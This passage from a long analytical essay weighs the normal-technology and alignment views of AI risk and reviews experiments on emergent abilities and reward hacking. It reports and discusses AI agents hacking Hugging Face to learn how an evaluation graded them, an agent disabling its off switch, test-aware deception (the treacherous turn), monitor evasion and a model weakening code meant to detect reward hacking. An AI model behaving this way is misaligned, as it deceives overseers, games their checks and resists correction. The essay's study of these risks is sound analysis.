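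They do not claim that the transition will be painless. In their reply to Thompson, they recall that computer worms once let 15-year-olds bring down major shopping websites. Security improved through better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Software that finds vulnerabilities on a scale no human can match has been freely available for years, and it became a core tool for defenders because they, like attackers, could use it.

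Alexander answers with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which someone whose enemy is an ordinary criminal needs a good password, but someone whose enemy is Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, is doomed whatever they do. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security but still worry whether their own staff are spies. Alexander argues that society should likewise avoid creating a superhuman adversary in the first place. He values control mainly as a way to gain time to find something better. He also doubts that AI can help with defence if the defenders' systems are misaligned too.

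The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable AI will become. But Narayanan and Kapoor have also grown more cautious about control. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard. By September 2026 they were saying that control was not a solved problem and would keep pace with capabilities only if people invested in it.

The phrase "whatever caused it" also fits some defences better than others. An offline backup is equally useful after a fire, a burglary or an AI agent's mistake. Monitoring for suspicious behaviour works less well against an agent that has information about what the monitor looks for. So measures that limit damage support this premise better than measures that rely on detecting misbehaviour.

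Another problem is that defences that work in principle might not be in place when people need them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is poor at the patient, coordinated policymaking that resilience requires, and they say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### 5. Badly specified agents will be ineffective before they are dangerous

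In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Developers get strange results when the reward does not quite match what they want. In a well-known example, an AI agent was supposed to win a boat race but could also score points by hitting targets. It learned to circle through the same targets and never finished the race.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training a system to maximise one objective over a long period is notorious for causing misalignment. But they think such a system would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. For example, a delivery company would soon get rid of a van that drove in circles to collect points. They also recommend research into AI designs that are less prone to the problem.

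This is the least developed of the five premises. An agent can be useless for its intended purpose and very good at something else. The boat raced terribly but was excellent at collecting points, and nobody was hurt because the points were in a game. The OpenAI agents in July 2026 were not ineffective in the relevant sense, since by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account they hacked a real company, Hugging Face, to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

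The incident shows that an agent with a bad objective can have considerable skill, but it does not entirely refute the premise, because the agents caused fairly little damage and people found out. Narayanan and Kapoor take the limited damage and the discovery as support for their continuity hypothesis. A more defensible premise would be that such agents will usually attract attention before they can do serious harm. That depends on how well agents can hide, which the paperclip errand cannot test because its robot makes no attempt to seem better behaved than it is.

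### Why they call catastrophic misalignment "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor use the asteroid YR4 to explain how research could show a risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit Earth or it was not, and the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements. Further observations showed that it would miss.

They contrast this with nuclear war. If an analyst puts the chance of one in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about future events, and more research is unlikely to remove it. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, because the risk rests on assumptions about AI systems that may be false.

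This affects how Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should make decisions. A common method is to multiply the value of an outcome by its probability and compare the result with the costs of prevention. They reject this method for AI catastrophe because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. Car insurers can use records of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but nobody has anything similar for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, and to choose policies that help even if their assumptions are wrong.

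Alexander objects that estimates of the risk of nuclear war also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. He also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. This last criticism is a good one, because if a lack of reliable probabilities is a reason to discount one risk, it is a reason to discount the others too.

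Alexander's other objection draws on COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps, one that saw cases growing and expected a pandemic, and another that thought very bad outcomes were rare and the pessimists were assuming too much. Alexander argues that waiting for proof of the assumptions was a mistake, because by then it was too late to prepare. He concedes that some scares come to nothing, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. He claims only that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if one were safe.

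The word "speculative" describes the kind of uncertainty a risk involves, not the size of the risk. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 when it had a 2% chance of impact. But the comparison with AI is limited because astronomers could observe YR4 years before any impact, while nobody can observe a superhuman AI system before someone builds it. Researchers therefore have to study weaker systems and hope that the results carry over.

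### Continuity without optimism

People who believe AI will fail in familiar ways can still expect it to go badly. In Thompson's summary of the normal-technology view, new technologies normally produce financial bubbles and monopolies, and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes a strange future that is neither normal nor the takeover that AI 2027 portrays. On this view, large social shocks deserve attention whether or not machines escape human control.

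The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that disasters are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the design of the whole system and can happen even when everyone does their job reasonably well.

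His best-known case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of what was happening in the reactor. AI agents could create similar conditions if many of them acted on one another's outputs quickly and without supervision. Adding safeguards also has limits as a solution, since each one is another part that people have to understand.

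*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI companies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger* to explain how an organisation comes to accept a practice that breaks its own safety rules because nothing terrible has happened so far. Engineers had seen on earlier flights that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers came to treat each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the cold might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

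Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such disasters and find signs of each at AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** NASA's slipping launch schedule meant that engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that a flight was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think that competition has put AI safety staff in the same position.
- **False assurance from past success.** When a company releases a model and no disaster follows, staff take it as proof that both the model and the tests were good, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time.
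- **Structural secrecy.** Information gets lost between departments without anyone hiding it. At Three Mile Island, staff handled small faults informally, and the warnings never reached people who could act on them. In an AI company, safety researchers' findings may not influence decisions about release.
- **Weak independent oversight.** Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. AI companies likewise write, run and enforce many of the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them.

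These mechanisms undermine some of Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurances. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to give AI more responsibility as it builds a good record, but at NASA people used a good record to justify accepting a known fault. They also cite aviation as an industry that has held AI to its existing safety standards, yet the 737 MAX shows that a mature regulator can come to rely too much on the company it oversees.

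The evidence that AI companies are on the same path is weaker. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, so their cases show how normalisation works but not how often it ends in catastrophe. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in healthcare, rail, aviation, nuclear power, and oil and gas, but they acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. Several safety researchers have publicly resigned and several companies have revised their safety policies, which could mean either that standards are slipping or that the companies are learning.

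Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If standards are slipping, the changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive over time. Anyone can check this, because companies publish their policies and revisions.

### Why familiar causes can do great harm

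The same mistake can do different amounts of harm. A lit match dropped in a field may burn some grass, but one dropped in a fuel depot could destroy a town. AI could make old mistakes more harmful by spreading the effects of each one more widely.

Suppose 100 firms each run their own record-keeping software, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing all its customers' data through carelessness. On average, one firm loses its data each year, and the others carry on. Now suppose they all switch to a single AI agent that is twice as reliable. The average loss falls to half a firm per year, but there is now a 0.5% chance each year that all 100 firms will lose their data at once. The cause is still carelessness, but the worst case is much worse.

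Narayanan and Kapoor have this problem in mind when they warn about an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They compare it to the computer worms of the 2000s, which could spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. This risk is one of their main reasons for wanting a competitive market with many AI systems. Such a market may not develop, even if future failures have the same causes as today's.

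Large failures can also be harder to learn from. After *Challenger*, investigators could examine the evidence, explain what had gone wrong and recommend reforms while most of society was unaffected. Barkett and colleagues fear that a sufficiently large AI failure might do too much damage to recover from, or be too poorly understood for people to prevent the next one. Improving the rules after an accident works only if enough people and institutions are left to do it.

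## The argument that capable agents will fail in new ways

Holders of the alignment view fear that a sufficiently capable AI agent could cause a failure too large for anyone to learn from. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training a system by its results can give it lasting aims that its developers did not intend.
2. Most aims give an agent a reason to keep its options open and avoid correction.
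3. A capable agent can tell when good behaviour pays, so good conduct in tests stops being evidence of good conduct later.
4. Developers tune safety methods on systems that could not succeed in a takeover, but the methods must work the first time on a system that could.
5. Capabilities may generalise further than alignment, so in unfamiliar situations a system may keep its skills and lose its good behaviour.

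Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed much of this argument in essays from 2022 and in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The idea of a treacherous turn comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The argument fails without the first premise, because a system with the right aims has no reason to hide them. It can hold without the fifth, because a system whose abilities grew slowly could still have the wrong aims and conceal them. Even if all five are true, they explain only how people could lose control of an AI system, and a catastrophe would take several further steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step needs its own evidence. Anyone who predicts extinction, for example, must explain why people around the world, in very different circumstances, could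 neither intervene nor adapt.

### 1. Training by results can produce the wrong aims

Reinforcement learning rewards a system's behaviour, whatever the reasons for it. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle complaints and rewards it whenever a customer gives five stars. As long as solving customers' problems is the only way to get five stars, an agent that wants to solve them will behave almost exactly like one that wants stars, so the training favours neither aim. If the company later lets the agent issue refunds, an agent that wants stars may start offering refunds in exchange for good reviews.

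Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, argued that training alone cannot align a powerful system, because the system will meet problems unlike those it trained on. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a long review of the debate on LessWrong, quotes his explanation of why beliefs are easier to correct than aims. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but does not correct a wrong aim that happens to produce the right behaviour in training.

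Nate Soares illustrates this with human evolution in *A central AI alignment problem*. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, directly or through relatives, and this produced hunger and sexual desire. Their descendants now understand genetics, but they still don't eat or have sex to spread their genes, and they have invented condoms.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection shaped a brain that learns, and that each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. An ancient person and a modern one are therefore more like the results of two separate training runs than like a single model trained in prehistoric Africa and then deployed in modern cities. Pope thinks the way a person acquires values over a lifetime is a much better guide than evolution to how an AI system will acquire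 them.

The LessWrong review agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev, who stands for the programmers. Ev wants people to pass on their genes as successfully as possible, so she gives them a brain that learns and some built-in drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, where they do about as well as they could. When she comes back in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, using birth control and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. Her tests were reasonable, but people later changed their surroundings far beyond anything she had tested.

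Some writers, including Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, find human history reassuring because people still want children and humanity has not died out. The review replies that whether Ev should be pleased depends on exactly what she wanted, a question with no answer because she is fictional. It adds that she would surely be surprised. The story shows how a careful designer could go wrong, but not how often this would happen with AI.

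AI developers also have some advantages over Ev. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before anyone starts rewarding them, so they may begin with something like human ideas of right and wrong. Developers also may not need to get a system's aims exactly right. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith criticises one of the central arguments of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his series of essays, he looks for ways to control AI systems' motives and options well enough that people can safely use the systems' labour.

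Trained systems sometimes learn the wrong thing, as the boat that circled for points did. But the premise also requires a system to learn an aim that lasts from one situation to the next. A system might instead learn a collection of habits that fit together badly, which could still cause accidents but would make long-term scheming less likely.

### 2. Most aims favour keeping options open

An agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, has more resources and can act freely. It therefore has a reason to seek these things even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing a report, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the off switch raises its chance of finishing from 80% to 100%, so the agent would disable it, even without any hostility towards its operators.

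As Sienicki and Sienicki note, this reasoning does not imply that every capable AI will seek power or resist intervention, because whether an agent gains from more resources or continued operation depends on its objective and the constraints on it.

The main objection is to the word "most". Perhaps most imaginable aims would favour disabling the switch, but developers do not pick aims at random. They can train an agent to treat disabling the switch as a bad outcome. If the agent in the example counts it as a loss equal to 0.3 of a finished report, disabling the switch is worth 0.7 and leaving it alone is worth 0.8, so the agent leaves it alone.

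That works only while the agent's reluctance to disable the switch outweighs what it would gain by doing so. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 50%, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.5, and the same agent does better by disabling it. Its developers may have tested it only at 20%, where it left the switch alone every time. They would rather have an agent that never disables the switch, whatever it stands to gain, but Soares expects trained restraints like this to fail once a system is capable enough to reason about what it loses by following them.

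Another objection is that many agents have short tasks, and an agent that books a flight gains nothing from surviving after the booking. But companies have reasons to want agents that pursue open-ended goals for months or years. The LessWrong review gives the example of an AI chief executive, which would be useless unless it could keep working out new things in areas nobody had predicted.

Yudkowsky uses the "strawberry problem" to explain what a solution would have to achieve. An AI system must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. If the system copies a strawberry and not something else, its developers have managed to direct it. If it then stops, they have also managed to limit it, which this premise suggests will be hard. Instead of stopping, the system might guard the plate in case someone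 moved the strawberries.

### 3. Good behaviour stops being evidence

The reasoning behind the treacherous turn is that an agent with the wrong aims and a reason to avoid correction also has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it.

A system that can recognise tests creates a problem for testers. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and that a well-meaning system passes any given test 99% of the time. If a system with a hidden aim would pass only half of the tests, one pass lowers their estimate from 10% to about 5%, and ten passes on independent tests lower it to about 0.01%. But if a system with a hidden aim recognises the tests and also passes 99% of the time, the estimate stays at 10% after any number of passes. Researchers have begun to measure how often models recognise tests.

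Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that researchers have seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, for developers to work on both before and after release. Tests for deception are already a standard part of safety evaluations, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to make deception easier to detect as well as to carry out.

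This reply is strongest when testers can use evidence that the agent does not control. Testers who could reliably read a system's internal workings could tell a well-meaning system from a deceptive one even if both passed every test. They could also learn something by staging a completely convincing opportunity for the system to misbehave. If they can do neither, they have only the system's behaviour to go on.

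In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander argues that computer security relies on assumptions that a hostile superhuman AI would break. Defenders can be certain that some of their tools, such as spam filters, are not working against them. Most attackers also put limited effort into any one victim, and hackers who get away with a crime are still subject to the law. Alexander takes spy agencies as his model because they can't count on any of this.

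Engineers improve their methods by studying failures, so it matters a great deal whether AI systems that deceive clumsily appear before ones that deceive well. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* describes two ways to respond to the danger of deceptive AI. Developers could be extremely cautious and try to make sure that no system ever lies about its intentions, or they could deal with deceptive systems as they arise. The second approach requires the early deceptive systems to be weak enough to catch.

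Models that deceive people clumsily might not appear before models that do it well, even if systems change gradually on the inside. *takes on takeoff* describes a scenario in which the concepts a model uses to understand the world drift further from human concepts as the model grows. Nothing looks different until the mismatch crosses a threshold, and then the model abruptly starts to deceive people. Some safety methods would then stop working. Others might keep working if they relied on features of the model that stayed the same, so it would help to know which features those are.

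### 4. Safety methods must work on the first critical try

Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that, with 100 years and unlimited retries, ordinary science could solve every difficulty he lists. He worries about the "first critical try", when developers first build a system that could kill everyone if they have made a mistake.

Yudkowsky draws an analogy with the history of neural networks. For decades researchers mostly used a function called the sigmoid to determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its inputs. The ReLU is a simpler function that outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. It became a standard choice for large networks, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and spread the word. He thinks that equally simple solutions to alignment may exist, and that people will have to make their first critical try without them.

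Soares likewise considers alignment a normal scientific problem, similar in kind to others that humanity has solved. He is pessimistic mainly because he believes almost nobody is working on the hardest parts. He would settle for a less than 50% chance that a system kills more than a billion people, rather than proof that it is safe.

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, challenged the first-try premise in an earlier post, *Continuity Assumptions*. He points out that a sudden step on a graph and a very steep slope look the same from far away, but the slope has points in between. People who picture a step tend to divide AI systems into weak ones, which cannot help solve alignment, and strong ones, which could help but would kill everyone first. If there is a slope instead, some systems will fall between these extremes, including ones that try to deceive people and are bad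 at it.

In Kulveit's example, developers train a large model and keep testing it on "tripwires", tasks that reveal attempts at deception or a treacherous turn. The model cannot go from hopeless at deception to defeating humanity in a single training step, so the developers would see it getting better at deception and could slow down or stop. They would also have a deceptive but incompetent system to experiment on, and this might convince people who doubted the danger. Then they could align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align its successor.

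Some replies to Kulveit are about speed. One commenter imagined a new training method that took a system from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. This would count as continuous progress but be too fast for anyone to learn much along the way. Kulveit answered that developers would still be choosing to continue the training, and could set up fast automatic checks to stop it at around human level. The commenter expected the real change to take a year or two, but thought competition would make a pause impossible. AI Futures Project writers, who also expect continuous progress, point out that every spot on Mount Everest is only slightly higher or lower than the spots next to it, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

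Checks could also fail if the system acted deceptively. Another commenter pointed out that even animals pretend to be injured or dead when it helps them, so an AI system might pretend that its progress had stalled at human level.

Even if progress is slow, practice on weaker systems also can't show how a system will behave when it has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, because developers have to run their tests where a catastrophe isn't possible. An earlier version may have behaved well only because it never had such an opportunity, and a slightly better version might be the first to get one after release.

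Intermediate systems are most helpful if they become useful for safety before they become dangerous. One commenter reads Yudkowsky as predicting the reverse, that AI will be able to kill everyone before it can help people perform a "pivotal act", a single action that ends the danger from other AI projects. Kulveit thinks this framing is partly why people imagine sudden jumps. He would rather preserve today's situation, in which no single AI system can kill everyone.

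That would require defences to stay ahead in every area at once, including plagues, power grids, nuclear weapons and information warfare. The commenter doubts they would. People defending a country have to obey laws and cannot fully trust their own AI systems, while an out-of-control system would have neither problem. For instance, an AI system might be able to find weaknesses in nuclear command computers, but armed forces are unlikely to give it the access it would need.

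Kulveit's argument weakens the claim that humanity will have only one try, but there might still be too few tries, or too little time between them. He himself warns that progress without jumps does not guarantee safety.

### 5. Capabilities may generalise further than alignment

Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems start to work very well in areas far from their training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while their alignment fails to carry over. This could happen without AI systems improving themselves. People can't redesign their own brains, but they can build aircraft that fly faster and higher than any bird and carry more cargo. Soares thinks they can do this because their intelligence became general enough, even though natural selection never tested them on building aircraft.

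He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, learn not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and it still follows that lesson in the new areas. But its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to avoid being turned off and to deceive people when that is useful.

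Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about clear thinking, just as someone who learns to add apples can also add coins. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions. He argues that nothing comparable pulls a system towards the aims its developers prefer, since good reasoning is useful for almost any aim. Better reasoning also breaks some good behaviour, because it makes a system more likely to notice that accepting shutdown conflicts with its other aims.

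Pope argues that human abilities grew rapidly for a reason that does not apply to AI training. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. He assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, which adds up to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes only one update in that time. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, passing on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned was enough for culture to advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

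AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and use much smaller runs to plan it. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps. Its cars exploded, but other carmakers can learn almost nothing about their own cars from that.

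Pope thinks rapid progress is possible if AI systems speed up AI research or collect their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects these changes to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and thinks researchers can study both processes in current systems. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through them. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and does not expect any of the advances to make any of the methods fail badly. For example, he expects training on people's ratings to still work when developers change how much data they use for a model of a given size.

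This is useful evidence about ordinary improvements such as Pope's eleven advances, but weaker evidence about a system that makes discoveries on its own. His account of human history is also open to question. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, for example when their young imitate them, so the ability to pass on knowledge may not fully explain the rise of human culture.

Quintin Pope says that once people understand why human abilities jumped, and know that the cause doesn't apply to AI, they should stop using evolution to forecast AI altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this standard would also exclude most other arguments from historical comparison. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor would have trouble using electricity to predict how fast AI will spread.

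According to the LessWrong review, Pope has explained only part of human progress. People generate and share ideas, but they also select the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. An AI system that could judge its own ideas in any field could move far beyond its training and keep finding options that its developers had never considered, which is the situation in which Ev's people surprised her.

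Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge have argued that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. The review summarises their point with the example of a plague. Most people don't know how to make one, but they know they are against it. If an AI system learned people's preferences in the same way, it could apply them to inventions that did not exist yet and ask when it was unsure.

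Both sides agree that knowing what people want is easier than achieving it. They disagree about whether the system will be robustly motivated to do what people want, which brings the argument back to the first premise. How closely people supervise the work also matters. People who take part in every step can clarify their wishes whenever something new comes up, but an agent that works alone for weeks has to guess and may not notice that it needs to ask.

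### Steinhardt's middle position

In *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of posts, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tried to find a position between the two ways of thinking, which he calls the Engineering and Philosophy worldviews. People with the Engineering worldview predict the future by studying present systems, and tend to see the Philosophy approach as confused and ungrounded. People with the Philosophy worldview rely more on thought experiments, and tend to think that most Engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side, but with more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical researcher in his field, whose sympathy he puts at roughly 0%.

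*Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) draws on a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can produce a difference in kind. Water, for example, gets steadily colder and then turns to ice. Steinhardt applies this idea to machine learning. He expects bigger systems to acquire abilities that nobody designed, so extending present trends will miss some of them.

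He therefore uses thought experiments as a guide in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, alongside the two more obvious anchors, current AI systems and human beings. But thought experiments leave out how real systems learn. The paperclip maximiser, for example, takes its instructions absurdly literally, whereas today's language models usually understand what someone means by a vague request.

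A commenter on *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* pointed out that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from Engineering, and asked whether Philosophy had ever made better predictions. Steinhardt replied that both approaches had strengths and limitations. He thought most people in his field relied about 95% on experiment and 5% on philosophy, and recommended a split closer to half and half.

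Bostrom's treacherous turn is probably the best example of philosophy anticipating a problem with AI. He described AI systems that behave well to avoid correction years before researchers found any deception in large language models. This is some evidence that thought experiments can identify real problems in advance, but much weaker evidence for the rest of his scenario, in which the deception succeeds.

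### What researchers can test now

Researchers can study a version of every premise in present systems, though each also makes a claim about systems that do not exist yet.

| Premise | Testable now | Not testable now |
|---|---|---|
| Training can produce the wrong aims | Reward a model on a flawed measure, then see what it pursues in a new situation | Whether much more capable systems will have aims that last |
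| Most aims favour keeping options open | Let an agent avoid shutdown, and vary how much it gains by doing so | Whether its restraint would hold if it could gain enormously |
| Good behaviour stops being evidence | Whether models recognise tests and behave differently in them | Whether a system that passes every test is hiding something |
| Safety methods must work on the first critical try | Whether methods built for one generation work on the next | Whether they would work on the first system able to take over |
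| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | Whether skills or good behaviour break down first in unfamiliar tasks | Whether a leap far beyond training would destroy good behaviour |

The first-try premise is the hardest to test, because a full test would require a system that could take over. Researchers can run rehearsals with lower stakes, and successful ones should make people more confident. How much more confident depends on how closely the rehearsals resemble the real situation, which is the point in dispute.

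The fifth premise has a different problem, which is that Soares discounts some reassuring results in advance. He gives little weight to language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions, because a system can know what people value without sharing those values. He also expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, which would give people a false sense of security.

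Soares says he could be proved wrong by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by AI systems that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He does not specify those levels and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. A long run of capable, well-behaved systems might therefore convince many other people that he is wrong well before it convinced him. He also admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because they have already seen most of the early warning signs he expects.

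## What experiments show about failures as models grow

Researchers can already test whether failures have changed as models have become more capable. Two questions bear on the dispute. The first is whether new failures appear abruptly, which would make tests on one generation of models a poor guide to the next. The second is whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, as a system with a wrong aim would, or in different ways, as a muddled person might.

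### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Steinhardt expected bigger systems to acquire abilities nobody had designed, and this soon became a research topic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If useful abilities arrive this way, dangerous ones might too.

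In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a long sum earns credit only when every digit is right, a model can get steadily better at individual digits while still scoring close to zero, and then its score will shoot up. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, the improvement often looked smooth and predictable.

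The reply probably doesn't explain all of the jumps, since finer measures smooth out some but not others, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). For example, copies of a model that differ only in their random starting points can each either have an ability or lack it, while the average over many copies rises gradually. This matters because a company usually releases a single copy.

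### Small gains and sudden outcomes

Even when a skill improves smoothly, its consequences may appear suddenly. Many tasks people give agents have steps that must all go right. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 1% of the time (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01).

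| Reliability per step | Finishes 5 steps | Finishes 20 steps | Finishes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost never |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 99%, it goes from almost always failing 20-step tasks to usually completing them. The per-step rate changes more gradually than the completion rate, so it is better for predicting what the next model will do. But many harms happen only if every step succeeds, as when a burglar has to pick all five of a building's locks, and for those the completion rate matters more.

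The calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose the agent with an 80% success rate per step learns to notice each failed step and retry it once. Its success rate per step rises to 96%, and its chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 1% to 44%. Checking its own work can therefore produce a jump even if the agent gets no better at any single attempt. More computing power can have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that raising the limit on how much computing power agents could use changed both how capable they seemed and how fast they seemed to be improving.

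Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published in December 2026. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. A model started without a login and had to recover one administrator's stored password data. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

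The jump from 0% to 100% comes from a test that credits only the final step, so it doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. The gap between the same two generations looks smaller on a test with several difficulty levels. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges. Most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

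AISI also lists reasons for caution about Zero Energy. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the machines at its edge. But AISI also saw behaviour that had not appeared in any of its earlier simulated networks. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Step-by-step arithmetic does not capture this change in ability, but the change is not a failure, because the models were doing what AISI had asked.

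### Thresholds in reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what people meant the measure to capture. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether reward hacking gets worse as agents become more capable. They built four simulated environments and wrote nine flawed rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that measured what they wanted. They trained agents on the flawed reward and scored them on the true one.

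The rewards were flawed in three ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for instance by penalising fuel-wasting acceleration too little compared with long journey times. Others replaced the goal with a similar one, or measured it over only part of the area that mattered.

In one environment, an AI system controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged into the traffic, while larger models stopped the car on the slip road because merging would have slowed everyone else. For example, suppose ten cars can travel at 100 km/h, but all eleven must slow to 90 km/h if the extra car joins them. The average speed is 90 km/h if it joins and about 91 km/h if it never moves, so stopping earns a higher reward even though that car never completes its journey.

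The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Four cases showed what the researchers call a phase transition, a sudden qualitative change in behaviour as the model grows. This casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that a badly specified agent will prove ineffective before it becomes dangerous. In the motorway example, the weaker agents drove sensibly, so tests on them would have found no problem. The flaw in the reward did damage only once an agent was capable enough to exploit it.

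The experiment does not show that such thresholds are common in practice. The agents were simple, the researchers had written the flawed rewards on purpose, and in four of the nine cases the true reward did not fall. Although the failure was sudden, anyone who measured journey times would have noticed the stopped car immediately.

In November 2025, an Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that reward hacking, or cheating on training tasks, can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. Just as the model learned to cheat, its results on tests for quite different misbehaviour worsened sharply. It became willing to cooperate with malicious people, and when the researchers had it work on code for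 detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of attempts.

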